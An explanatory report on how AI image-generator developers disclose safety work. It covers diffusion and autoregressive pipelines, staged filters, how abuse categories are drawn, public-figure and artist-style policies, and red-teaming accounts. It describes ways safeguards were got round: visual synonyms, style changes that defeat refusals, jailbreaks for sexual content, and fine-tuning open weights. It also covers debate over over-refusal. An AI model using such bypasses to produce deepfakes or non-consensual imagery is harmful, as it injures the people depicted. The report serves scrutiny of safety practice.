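# Public Safety Disclosures by Developers of AI Image Generators

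## What an image generator is and what its safety documents contain

An AI image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures based on a written description (a "prompt"), uploaded images, or both. Companies offer these models inside chatbots, in design software and as services that programmers can build on. OpenAI's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some people use image generators for abuse, such as making fake photographs of politicians or sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Developers publish safety documents that describe the abuse they expect, how they tested for it and what they did to prevent it. Judging these documents requires some knowledge of how the models work and at which points a company can step in.

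### From prompt to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. The developer collects a very large number of captioned images, adds random noise to them and trains a neural network to remove it. After training, the network can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into an image that fits a new caption. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model of this kind that has 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and was trained with a method called flow matching.

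In the simplest version of flow matching, the training program blends a real image x₁ with an image of pure noise x₀: xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, where t lies between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, t and the image's caption, and predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the real image. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction across the training images. To generate an image, the program starts with fresh noise at t = 0 and moves in small steps along the predicted direction until t reaches 1. The result is normally a new image, so a filter that only recognises known forbidden images will miss it.

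OpenAI took a different approach in March 2025. The image generator described in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from the request and the pieces so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. It is also part of the same network as the chatbot. In the older arrangement, described in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 rewrites the user's message as a more detailed prompt, and a separate image model receives only that prompt. The image model therefore often works from words the user didn't type, and the rewriting gives the developer one more place to intervene.

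### Three abilities that changed the risk

OpenAI listed three abilities of the GPT-4o generator that matter for abuse: photorealistic output, editing of uploaded images, and reliable text inside a picture.

Developers discuss photorealism most. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) both name "heightened realism" as the new danger, because without safeguards it would allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events.

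Image editing put more people at risk. A generator that works only from text can draw a recognisable likeness of people who appear often in its training data, mostly famous people. One that accepts uploads needs only a single photograph of a neighbour or classmate. Uploaded photographs are the main route to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Several of OpenAI's protections for DALL·E 3 relied on names. The system removed the names of public figures from prompts and kept a blocklist of specific people, but these measures don't protect a private person whose photograph is uploaded.

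Legible text makes fake documents and screenshots easier to produce. It also lets images contain dangerous instructions, so developers have to check for those too. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for infographics that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins, and had a bioweapons expert check the results. In a few cases, the expert judged the images accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology.

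### Where a request can be stopped

If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to show the colleague naked, the attempt can fail in six places, according to OpenAI's documents. The details below come from different generations of OpenAI's products.

Developers apply the earliest safeguard months before a user makes a request, by filtering the training data so that the model has less forbidden material to learn from. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent images and some hate symbols. Women were over-represented in the sexual images that the filters caught, so broad filtering also biased the model against drawing women in general. OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful content. Even with filtering, early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual imagery. OpenAI (2025) also describes keeping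 child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of training data and reporting users who try to upload it. In this report, CSAM includes AI-generated material.

The chat model comes next, and it can decline the request. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT could refuse to write the prompt. Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode", in which the system reasons and searches the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a bad request into a safe one where it can, so the user in the example might get an ordinary, fully clothed portrait of the colleague.

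A separate check then examines the prompt. In 2023 the check used lists of blocked words, along with classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories such as allowed and not allowed. By Images 2.5, OpenAI was using a language model to compare each request with its policies. Users can get around prompt checks with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as asking for "red liquid" instead of blood.

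OpenAI also checks the uploaded photograph itself. To find known CSAM, it uses hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares it with fingerprints of confirmed abuse images, some of them from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. A classifier from Thorn looks for uncatalogued material. Neither tool protects the colleague, because the photograph itself is innocent. The harm comes from combining it with an instruction, which may also be worded innocently. For Images 2.5, OpenAI lists a combined analysis of image and prompt, aimed at malicious edits, that it does not list for Images 2.0.

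If a request gets through the earlier stages, the system generates the image and checks it before the user sees it, so this check does not depend on how the request was worded. In DALL·E 3, a classifier that detected a sexual image could trigger a second attempt that steered the diffusion process away from anything the classifier would flag. In the 2026 products, a "safety reasoning model" trained to reason about content policies checks the finished image and blocks it if it violates them.

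In the last stage, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse that only becomes visible across many requests. The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards describe this review for biological misuse and say that OpenAI suspends accounts in some cases where it finds a continuing pattern.

OpenAI also marks its images, which helps people recognise them later but doesn't prevent their creation or misuse. Images 2.5 uses both metadata in an industry format called C2PA, which travels with the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind embedded in the image itself.

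Most of these layers are part of a product, not the model inside it. OpenAI gave outside testers of DALL·E 3 access through ChatGPT and the API, the interface for programmers. The two had partly different safeguards and could give different results for the same request. A test result from ChatGPT may therefore not hold for a third-party app built on the same model.

### Hosted and open-weight models

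Every stage after data filtering is designed for a hosted model, meaning one that the developer or a partner runs on its own servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files and run them on their own computers. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known early example. Whoever runs the files decides which checks to apply, and may apply none. The developer can include a filter in the download, but the user can delete it. The developer also has no account to suspend and no record of requests to review.

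The remaining protections come from data filtering and from whatever the developer trained into the model itself, such as a tendency to answer sexual prompts with clothed figures. A user can weaken these too by training the model further on the kind of images that the developer filtered out. The developer cannot fix a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a hosted service can change its filters quickly.

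OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, a hosted model, gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards around a model can matter. The test used deliberately hostile prompts. In standard mode, 22% of the images the model generated broke OpenAI's policy, but under 1% both broke the policy and got past the filters. Someone running the model without those safeguards would see a violation rate of roughly 22% on similar prompts. For an open-weight release, the useful test is therefore of the model alone, and a good score on the developer's own website is weak evidence that the downloaded model is safe.

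### Model cards and system cards

Model cards predate the current generation of image generators. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. They were concerned about errors, especially those that affect some groups more than others. Commercial face-detection software had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and nothing in the documentation of such products would have warned a buyer. The electronics industry already had datasheets stating how a component performs under different conditions, and Mitchell, Wu and colleagues wanted similar documents for machine learning.

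"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Under the template, developers should report results separately for different groups, and for combinations such as age and gender together. The paper's two worked examples are a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

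The models in both examples give answers that are right or wrong, which does not describe an image generator well. Its worst results are often pictures that a user wanted and worked to get. The template has a place for out-of-scope uses, but none of its nine parts covers filters or attempts to get round them. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" also accepts that a description of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and says that a card need not reveal proprietary techniques.

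A system card covers the whole product, including its filters. System cards for image generators began with a document that OpenAI published with DALL·E 2 in April 2022, under the heading "Risks and Limitations"; the DALL·E 3 card links to it as a system card. Its opening lines, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports on AI failures), introduce it as a summary of initial findings on potential risks and of the measures against them during a limited preview. In another passage, quoted in a press report in the same database, OpenAI conceded that even a harmless preview might spur others to invest in similar technology.

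The DALL·E 3 card of October 2023 set the pattern for later ones. In it, OpenAI described its data filtering and other safeguards, the work of outside red teamers (testers who deliberately try to make a system produce forbidden output), and its own measurements of the main risks. The red teaming already covered biological, chemical and weapon-related risks. In the 2026 cards, OpenAI also assesses each model under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm, and gives provenance its own section.

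Companies use the two names loosely, so a document's name is a poor guide to its contents. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a document on a CSAM classifier and called it a model card. Its headings are close to those of the 2018 template: data, evaluation, performance across demographic groups, intended uses, and known limitations. Microsoft's document for MAI-Image-2.6 is also called a model card, but it mentions prompt and output filters, which belong to the product around the model.

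### Policies, transparency reports and launch posts

Developers often publish three other kinds of document alongside the cards. One is the usage policy, which lists what users may not do. OpenAI's policy for DALL·E 2, for example, prohibited violent, adult and political images. Until someone measures how well the company enforces a policy, it is evidence only of what the company forbids.

Transparency reports describe what happened while a product was in use. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which hosts its system cards, links to separate reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety. Developers usually publish a system card around launch, before the public has had much chance to misuse the product, so the two kinds of document cover different periods and often different products.

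Launch posts are advertisements that include some facts. In its post for Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote one short paragraph about safety, mentioned checks on prompts and images, and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

### Who publishes what

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major image release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is a dated list that covers Google's image models along with its other models. Microsoft publishes a model card and a separate summary of the training data.

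| Developer | Type of document | Recent image models covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System card | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026), 2.5 (September 2026), 2.6 (model launched November 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Model card | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (June 2026), Nano Banana 2.1 (October 2026) |
| Microsoft | Model card and data summary | MAI-Image-2.6 and 2.6-Flash (September 2026) |

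The amount of evidence varies far more than the table shows. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported the results of its hostile prompts in nine categories for two versions of the model and the previous release, and noted which differences were statistically significant. In a card dated four days earlier, Microsoft reported tests across "a range of adversarial safety scenarios" and described the results as broadly consistent with those of the previous version, but gave no safety figures.

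## How developers name and divide the abuses

Before testing an image generator for abuse, a developer has to divide abuse into categories, such as sexual content or harassment. The developer usually bases its test prompts on these categories and often gives each one its own score. For the GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic conversations to probe each part of its policy, then reported some of the results by risk area. Outsiders can't see how the system handled an abuse without its own category, even if it turned up in the tests. The published categories are therefore good evidence of what a developer looked for, but much weaker evidence of what people can do with the model.

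### Seven lists side by side

The oldest list in the table below is for DALL·E 2. Its six headings come from *DALL·E 2*, an article that the newsletter Year 2049 published during the model's limited preview. Google's categories come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), and the company reused them word for word in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). Microsoft's come from its *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026). Black Forest Labs, a German company that releases open-weight image models, concentrates on two abuses, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

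| Developer and product | Abuses and risks named | Closest place for sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DALL·E 2 (2022) | Explicit images; bias in how people are represented; harassment, including bullying and exploitation; false or misleading images; economic effects; copyright and trademarks | Explicit content, or harassment |
| OpenAI, DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | Racy content; bias and representation; body image; dis- and misinformation; public figures; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; copyright and trademarks; artist styles | Racy content, or public figures |
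| OpenAI, GPT-4o images (March 2025) | Child safety; artist styles; public figures; bias; erotic content; violent, abusive or hateful imagery; instructions for illicit activities | Erotic content, where OpenAI mentions them by name |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Sexual; hate; violence/gore; extremism; self-harm; political; abuse; nonviolent and violent wrongdoing; other | Sexual, or other |
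| Google DeepMind, Gemini image models (November 2025 and February 2026) | Child sexual abuse and exploitation; hate speech; dangerous content; harassment; sexually explicit content; medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus | Sexually explicit content, or harassment |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2 (March 2026) | Eight harm categories, not named. Four "common risk areas": violence or gore; sexual content or nudity; public figures; trademarked or other protected material | Sexual content or nudity |
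| Black Forest Labs | CSAM; NCII | NCII |

Microsoft's red team planned attacks in eight harm categories and brought in subject experts, but Microsoft didn't name the categories. The card lists only four risk areas, which Microsoft describes as common to image generators. Even if all four are among the eight, the other four are unnamed, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft tested for harassment, self-harm or child abuse.

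The categories in these lists are also based on different criteria. "Violence" describes what a picture shows, "public figures" describes who is in it, and "copyright" concerns whose rights it may infringe. OpenAI's "other" category for Images 2.5 includes jailbreak attempts, which are tricks for getting past the safeguards and can lead to any kind of picture. A fake photograph of a senator in bed with an aide could count as sexual, political or other. OpenAI doesn't explain how it assigns a prompt that fits several categories, so a category's score may leave out some of the abuse its name suggests.

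OpenAI's early lists of harms included problems that users hadn't asked for, and some of these later disappeared from the lists. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced a suggestive picture when asked for a person enjoying a picnic, and OpenAI found the problem most noticeable in images of women. The DALL·E 3 system card also had a heading for body image, because the model tended to draw people who fit conventional ideals of beauty. Bias still had its own section in March 2025. When a prompt described an individual without stating a gender, 79% of the people in GPT-4o's pictures were male, down from 86% with DALL·E 3. The Images 2.5 card has no heading for any of these problems. OpenAI based its scores on prompts written to draw out forbidden images, and such a test can't detect whether a system sexualises women in response to ordinary requests.

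A company may have worked on a category of abuse that is missing from its published results. Child safety had its own section in OpenAI's 2025 addendum but has no row in the results of the later Images 2.5 card. OpenAI mentions several sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors" in that card but doesn't give their results.

The same heading may cover different rules in different lists. In 2022, OpenAI barred violent and political images from DALL·E 2 outright. By March 2025 it generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional pictures but tried to block photorealistic gore in certain contexts. It also allowed hate symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings. "Political" is a category of violation for Images 2.5, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card which political pictures break its policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids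 political campaigning and election interference, so a campaign poster may be a violation while a satirical cartoon is not. A lower failure rate under the same heading can therefore come from better filters or from a looser rule.

OpenAI has also changed how it uses categories. Its *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reports a shift from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to judging the real risk of harmful output. The change is reasonable, because OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 counted nudity in a medical context as a violation, though many such pictures harm nobody. But outsiders then need to know how the company decides that an image is harmful, and the card includes neither those criteria nor results by category. OpenAI published results by category five months later, with Images 2.5.

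### Sexual images of real people

Google's list has an entry for bad medical advice but none for sexual images of real people, because Google didn't write it specifically for images. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), one set of content policies guides the output of its AI products across text, images and other media. A shared list has some advantages, since Gemini can answer in words and pictures, and an infographic can contain dangerous medical advice just as a paragraph can.

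The drawback is that an abuse specific to pictures has to fit under a heading meant for everything. A fake nude of a colleague would presumably count as sexually explicit content, along with pornography featuring people who don't exist. Some developers might reasonably allow that kind of pornography for adults, but the fake nude has a victim, whatever the developer thinks of pornography. The harassment entry doesn't fit much better, since its example in Google's cards is encouraging violence against people. The cards also refer to Google's separate Prohibited Use Policy, which sets rules for users, so the lack of an entry for fake nudes doesn't mean Google permits them. But readers can't tell from the list whether Google tested for them separately.

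OpenAI's Images 2.5 card has a similar gap that is harder to explain. OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes as the new danger, but the results table has no row for them. A footnote places "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "other", together with religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on an image. OpenAI gives a single result for the whole group: 1.64% of the prompts led to a forbidden image with the main model. It doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind. If most were about religious satire and the system handled them well, the figure could be low even if the system often allowed forbidden edits of real people.

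Some sexual deepfakes may be in the "sexual" row instead. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI covered them under erotic content and described "heightened safeguards" against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and sexual deepfakes of any type. The addendum stated the rule more clearly, but its score still combined deepfakes with erotic pictures of invented people. None of the four OpenAI documents from 2023 to 2026 gives a separate result for sexual images of real people.

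### Public figures: from a block to an opt-out

OpenAI's rules on public figures have changed more than its rules on private individuals. With DALL·E 3, it tried to prevent all images of public figures, citing the risk of misinformation and ethical questions about consent and misrepresentation. The early model drew celebrities reliably, sometimes even when the prompt used a phrase such as "a famous pop-star" instead of a name. OpenAI analysed requests from an early trial and found about 3,500 images of public figures.

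OpenAI added refusals and a classifier that removed images of public figures after generation. It also took names out of prompts, sometimes with strange results. A request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing so, and Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became "a well-respected elderly black politician". The block worked by OpenAI's own measure, since none of the images from 500 synthetic prompts about public figures showed one. But it treated these two requests like any other for a public figure, though few viewers would have mistaken the resulting images for news photographs.

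In March 2025, OpenAI dropped its block on depicting adult public figures, so the GPT-4o generator could draw a politician or actor from a name alone. The safeguards were the same as for edits of uploaded photographs, including limits on erotic, violent and hateful images. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, and adults could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

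Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave a fuller defence that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argued that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what other people may create. Jang also said that companies tend to weigh the small everyday pleasures of a new tool against its worst possible use, and always give the worst case more weight. Nobody counts the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents, because they are never made. Jang added that refusals could themselves cause offence. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, as if those features were insulting. Jang didn't want OpenAI to judge which public figures were important enough to protect, and presented the opt-out list as a way to let people decide for themselves. The programmer Simon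 Willison (2025) singled out the point about trusting users as one that resonated.

This is a good argument for allowing caricature. It is weaker for realistic fakes, as a writer for the technology site BGR pointed out that spring. People who could draw satirical cartoons of politicians never needed ChatGPT, and readers recognise a cartoon as satire. The new ability was making pictures that viewers can't distinguish from photographs. Jang's point about invisible losses also applies to the people in the pictures, because harm to someone who never learns that a fake exists, and so can't complain about it, goes uncounted.

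BGR also asked where the opt-out list was, how to join it, and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before releasing the generator. By July, OpenAI's policy page *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) linked to an opt-out form. Even so, the person depicted has to hear about the tool, find the form and apply. The addendum doesn't specify whether opting out also stops edits of an uploaded photograph.

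People depicted by OpenAI's video tool, Sora 2, and their families made similar objections in October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Hollywood studios and actors' unions were concerned about performers appearing without their consent. Zelda Williams called videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, "disgusting"; he had died years earlier and could not opt out. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made videos that the company called disrespectful, and then issued new policies. The dispute was about the same choice between asking permission first and waiting for complaints. OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora, according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

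Private people have even less protection from an opt-out. A civil-society response to OpenAI, published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*, argued that controls inside an app aren't enough when ordinary people have no practical way to find or challenge misuse of their likeness across the web. Private people often learn of a fake when somebody sends it to them, whereas a celebrity may have lawyers and fans who notice it.

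OpenAI's current rule is the same for famous and unknown people. The November 2026 usage policies prohibit impersonation and the use of another person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This wording seems to allow a cartoon of a prime minister but not a realistic fake. Neither these policies nor the Images 2.5 card mentions the opt-out, so public figures can't tell from them whether it still exists.

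Some users find the rules too strict. In *Feature Request*, an August 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked for an exception for traditional fine art, arguing that a painting is less likely to deceive than a photograph. Someone replied that they had passed the request on. One forum post is slight evidence, but it suggests that the system may still refuse some pictures that the written policy appears to allow.

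### Artists' styles

OpenAI was more cautious about living artists. With DALL·E 3 in 2023, it began refusing requests for pictures in their styles and used a blocklist of names, citing concern in the creative community. It kept the refusal in March 2025, in the same document that relaxed the rule on public figures. OpenAI called the refusal a "conservative approach" while it learned how artists used the tool. It didn't explain why artists should get automatic protection when politicians have to opt out. One possible reason is that artists' livelihoods are at stake, while the public has an interest in mocking politicians.

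The rule soon became difficult to apply. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* reported that the new generator could produce pictures that looked traced from the work of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reported OpenAI's response that it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". Hayao Miyazaki, the director most associated with the Ghibli look, was alive at the time, so a prompt naming him should fail while one naming the studio should work, even if both would produce much the same picture.

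The system didn't apply the rule consistently either. When The Decoder tried Ghibli prompts, some triggered copyright warnings and others produced the images. The site suggested that the warnings might come from the language model's behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction. A refusal in testing is therefore poor evidence of a company's policy.

OpenAI's rule on artists' styles is unclear as of December 2026. Neither the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 nor the November usage policies mention such styles. The policies forbid attempts to infringe intellectual property rights, but that ban doesn't replace the old refusal, because copyright generally protects particular works and not a style. The refusal may still be in the product, but if OpenAI has dropped it, none of these documents records the change.

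Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars people who submit AI-generated pictures to the company's stock library from using the name of an artist, a known real person or a fictional character in their prompts, or the phrase "in the style of". The policy makes no exception for satire, but that omission matters less for a stock library than for a general chatbot.

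### A stranger in swimwear

A user might upload a photograph of a woman in the street whom he doesn't know and ask for the same picture with her in a bikini. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made many requests like this in early 2026. The request is abusive because the woman didn't agree to it, even though the prompt contains no sexual language and the resulting image may show nothing unusual for a beach.

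Two of the products can't edit a stranger's photo. OpenAI describes DALL·E 3 as taking only text prompts, and Microsoft lists text as the only input for MAI-Image-2. A written description of a stranger won't reproduce her face, so neither company would have had a reason to count this edit. Microsoft's list of abuses mentions depictions of public figures but not of private people.

DALL·E 2 accepted uploaded pictures. Editing one to show the person in a bikini would fit best under harassment, bullying and exploitation, since a bikini isn't explicit content in the usual sense. For Black Forest Labs, the edited picture doesn't count as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) if the company's definition requires nudity or a sexual act.

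In the GPT-4o addendum, the edit could fall under the section on erotic content, as a sexual deepfake, or the one on violent, abusive or hateful imagery. In the latter section, OpenAI acknowledges that users may bully someone in ways that only the target would recognise. The choice of category can also affect the system's scores. OpenAI measured how often the system avoided forbidden images and how often it avoided over-refusal, which means refusing requests that OpenAI's policy allows. If the grader treats swimwear as ordinary clothing, a system that protects the woman by refusing the edit gets a worse over-refusal score.

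When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o generator, its rule for pictures of children was much simpler than its rule for pictures of adults. It allowed no edits at all to photorealistic pictures of children, whether or not an edit, such as adding a bikini, was sexual. It also tuned its age classifier to label borderline cases as children.

With Images 2.5, "other" is the most likely category because of the footnote about compromising depictions of real people, though "sexual" and "abuse" are also possible. OpenAI might also not count the picture as a violation at all. Its grader sorts the result of each prompt into one of three groups: a safe image, an unsafe image that the filters blocked, or an unsafe image that got through. If the grader detects only a woman in a bikini, the finished edit counts as safe and improves the safety score.

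OpenAI's written rules cover the case better than its test categories do. The July 2025 policy page prohibits editing a picture of any real individual without their "explicit consent", regardless of what the edit shows them wearing. The current usage policies also prohibit the edit if viewers could mistake it for a real photograph. It may also count as "non-consensual intimate content", a phrase the policies don't define. These rules are hard to enforce because a woman trying out swimwear on her own photograph could send exactly the same request, and nothing in the picture or the prompt would show whether the person pictured had agreed.

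The edit doesn't obviously fit any category on Google's list. It isn't sexually explicit, and it doesn't encourage violence, which is the example given for harassment. The same kind of edit appears elsewhere in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, where the company includes "virtual try on" among the abilities it tested for quality. In virtual try on, the model puts new clothes on a person in a photograph.

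## What developers report about red teaming

After deciding which images to forbid, a developer can ask red teamers to try to generate them. The red teamers can be employees or outsiders. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* also counts attacks written by an AI model as red teaming.

Developers publish only a summary of their red teaming, from two sentences to several pages long, and readers have to judge from it how hard the testers tried. Readers can judge this better if they know who the testers were, which version of the system they tested, what they managed to produce and what the company changed as a result.

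### Who did the testing

OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to attack DALL·E 2 in February 2022, before its release, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used both staff and outside testers. It thanked 16 testers by name and added that taking part didn't mean endorsing its release plans. Publishing the names lets anyone look up the testers' expertise.

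*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI chooses testers. For the language model GPT-4, the company gave priority to expertise in natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting on its own. For DALL·E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading images and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also argue that external testers make the results more trustworthy because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

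Maginative's *OpenAI Invites Domain Experts to Join New Red Teaming Network* reported that members of OpenAI's network of outside experts sign non-disclosure agreements and are paid. Payment is reasonable for work that can involve hours of disturbing material. But OpenAI also chooses the testers and writes the public account of their work, and the agreements may prevent a tester who finds that account too flattering from saying so.

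OpenAI disclosed less about its testers in later documents. For the GPT-4o image generator, it used people from its network and from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human-labelled data, but didn't say how many there were or what backgrounds they had. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention outside red teamers, though outsiders may still have tested both products. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with an automated set of hostile prompts and asked one bioweapons expert to check a separate set of images. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted biology and cybersecurity tests written for language models, had the image model write its answers inside pictures, and graded the answers.

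Microsoft used its own AI Red Team to test MAI-Image-2 and brought in subject experts to evaluate it. The *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) contains almost the same description. Neither card includes the number of testers or makes clear whether the experts worked for Microsoft.

Google DeepMind says that "specialist teams" red teamed Gemini 3 Pro Image, deliberately looking for weaknesses. It says that "trust assurance" evaluators from outside the model development team independently assessed "responsibility and safety governance decisions". This separation has some value because the people who build a model usually want to see it released. However, these evaluators may still be Google employees, and Google doesn't mention any testers from outside the company. It is also unclear whether the evaluators attacked the model themselves or only reviewed other people's decisions.

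| Product | Testers | Version tested | Failures described | Changes described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | 23 outside researchers | Before the limited preview | Innocent wording that got sexual images past the filters | Stronger safeguards; release to trusted users only |
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Staff and outside experts, 16 people named | Several stages, through the API and ChatGPT | Examples in most risk areas | New refusals, blocklists and classifiers |
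| GPT-4o images (2025) | Staff, then outside experts and Scale AI; number not given | Raw model (staff); system with safeguards (outsiders) | None individually | None linked to a particular failure |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Automated prompts and one bioweapons expert | Whole system for the automated prompts | A few images that might help a novice make dangerous substances | Image-specific biology policy |
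| MAI-Image-2 (March 2026) | Microsoft's red team and subject experts; number not given | Before and after safeguards | None individually | Fixes, not specified |
| MAI-Image-2.5 (June 2026) | Microsoft's red teams and subject experts; number not given | Before and after safeguards | None | Fixes, not specified |
| MAI-Image-2.6 (September 2026) | Not given | Product with safeguards | None | None |
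| Gemini 3 Pro Image (November 2025) | Specialist teams and separate evaluators; number not given | Not given | None | None |

### Before or after the safeguards

The same tester can get very different results depending on which version of the system the developer provides. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-off. Testing a model without safeguards shows what the developer has to guard against and may reveal unexpected dangers, but the finished product will block some of the failures that testers find. Testing the finished product shows which attacks still work, but it may miss abilities that users could reach once someone finds a way around the filters.

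Microsoft used both internal and external testers to red-team MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.5. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the two groups different tasks. Its staff first tested what the model itself could do and used the results to choose topics for the external testers, who then tried to get past the safeguards with their own jailbreaks.

Red teamers tested DALL·E 3 at various points in its development, through both ChatGPT and the API. The examples in the red teaming section of its system card all come from ChatGPT, so they don't show which attacks would have worked through the API.

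### What they found and what changed

The DALL·E 3 system card has the most detail about failures. Testers bypassed refusals to make misleading pictures by asking for a different visual style, which also made some of the fakes more believable. They also produced realistic scenes of events that never happened, including political ones. But the model had only a limited ability to forge official documents, and testers concluded that other software was still better for this.

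After testers got past the prompt checks with visual synonyms (innocent substitutes for forbidden words), OpenAI concluded that the system needed several layers of protection. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers had earlier found a category of such substitutions that got past DALL·E 2's protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before deployment.

The testers of DALL·E 2 also influenced its release. One of their main suggestions was to give access only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. When Vox published its article, about 400 people could use the system: OpenAI employees and board members, along with academics and creative professionals the company had picked. None could use it commercially. This is the only one of these accounts in which testers' advice clearly affected who got access.

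Even the detailed DALL·E 3 system card was incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues wrote a year later that open-ended testing of DALL·E 3 had uncovered gaps in three areas: misleading images, jailbreaks for sexual content, and self-harm imagery. The card has sections on the first two but none on self-harm. A category's absence from a system card is therefore only weak evidence that testers found no problems in it.

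Microsoft mostly describes the process it used to red team MAI-Image-2. The red team imitated attackers of different skill levels, from people typing plain requests to people using advanced methods. It reported the weaknesses it found to the model's developers, who tried to fix them. The red team then attacked the updated model to see whether the fixes worked and what weaknesses remained. Microsoft calls this a "break-fix cycle" and says it went through multiple rounds.

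In two sentences on the result, Microsoft reports that the number of findings "decreased significantly" and that the remaining ones generally required "moderate to high levels of adversarial effort". It gives no count for the first round or the last, so the drop could have been from 500 weaknesses to 50 or from 10 to 4. The number also depends on how long the team worked and whether it counted one trick that succeeded with ten prompts as one finding or ten.

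The sentence about effort means that some attacks still worked after the fixes, and that a moderately determined person could reproduce some of them. The word "generally" also allows for easier attacks. Elsewhere in the card, Microsoft states that its evaluations of specific content areas found the model similar to comparable image generators, and that these evaluations appear further down. The safety section contains no such comparison, while the quality section gives scores with margins of error for seven kinds of picture.

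The later cards are less clear. MAI-Image-2.5 added editing of uploaded images, and Microsoft launched it on 2 June 2026 in products that included PowerPoint and OneDrive Photos, where people keep personal photographs. Its card describes the same cycle of attacks and fixes, but refers to "multiple" harm categories instead of eight and omits the two sentences of results. Microsoft promised to update the card when evaluation data became available. It also listed training as "ongoing", so the red team had tested a model that was still changing.

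By September, Microsoft had also stopped giving an account of red teaming. It described the safety of MAI-Image-2.6 only by comparison with the previous version. If that version was 2.5, Microsoft had left its red-team results out of the launch card. Microsoft still promises to update the card "as training completes", although it gives 22 July as the date training ended.

Google DeepMind provides no red-team results for Gemini 3 Pro Image, not even a general statement that the number of failures fell. For more about safety, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which the image generator is based. Its tables compare the image model with competitors on 16 measures of quality. Under "known limitations", Google lists blurry small text and occasional confusion between left and right, but no type of harmful image. Its testers looked for weaknesses and may well have found some, but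 readers cannot tell whether they did.

### Turning attacks into automated tests

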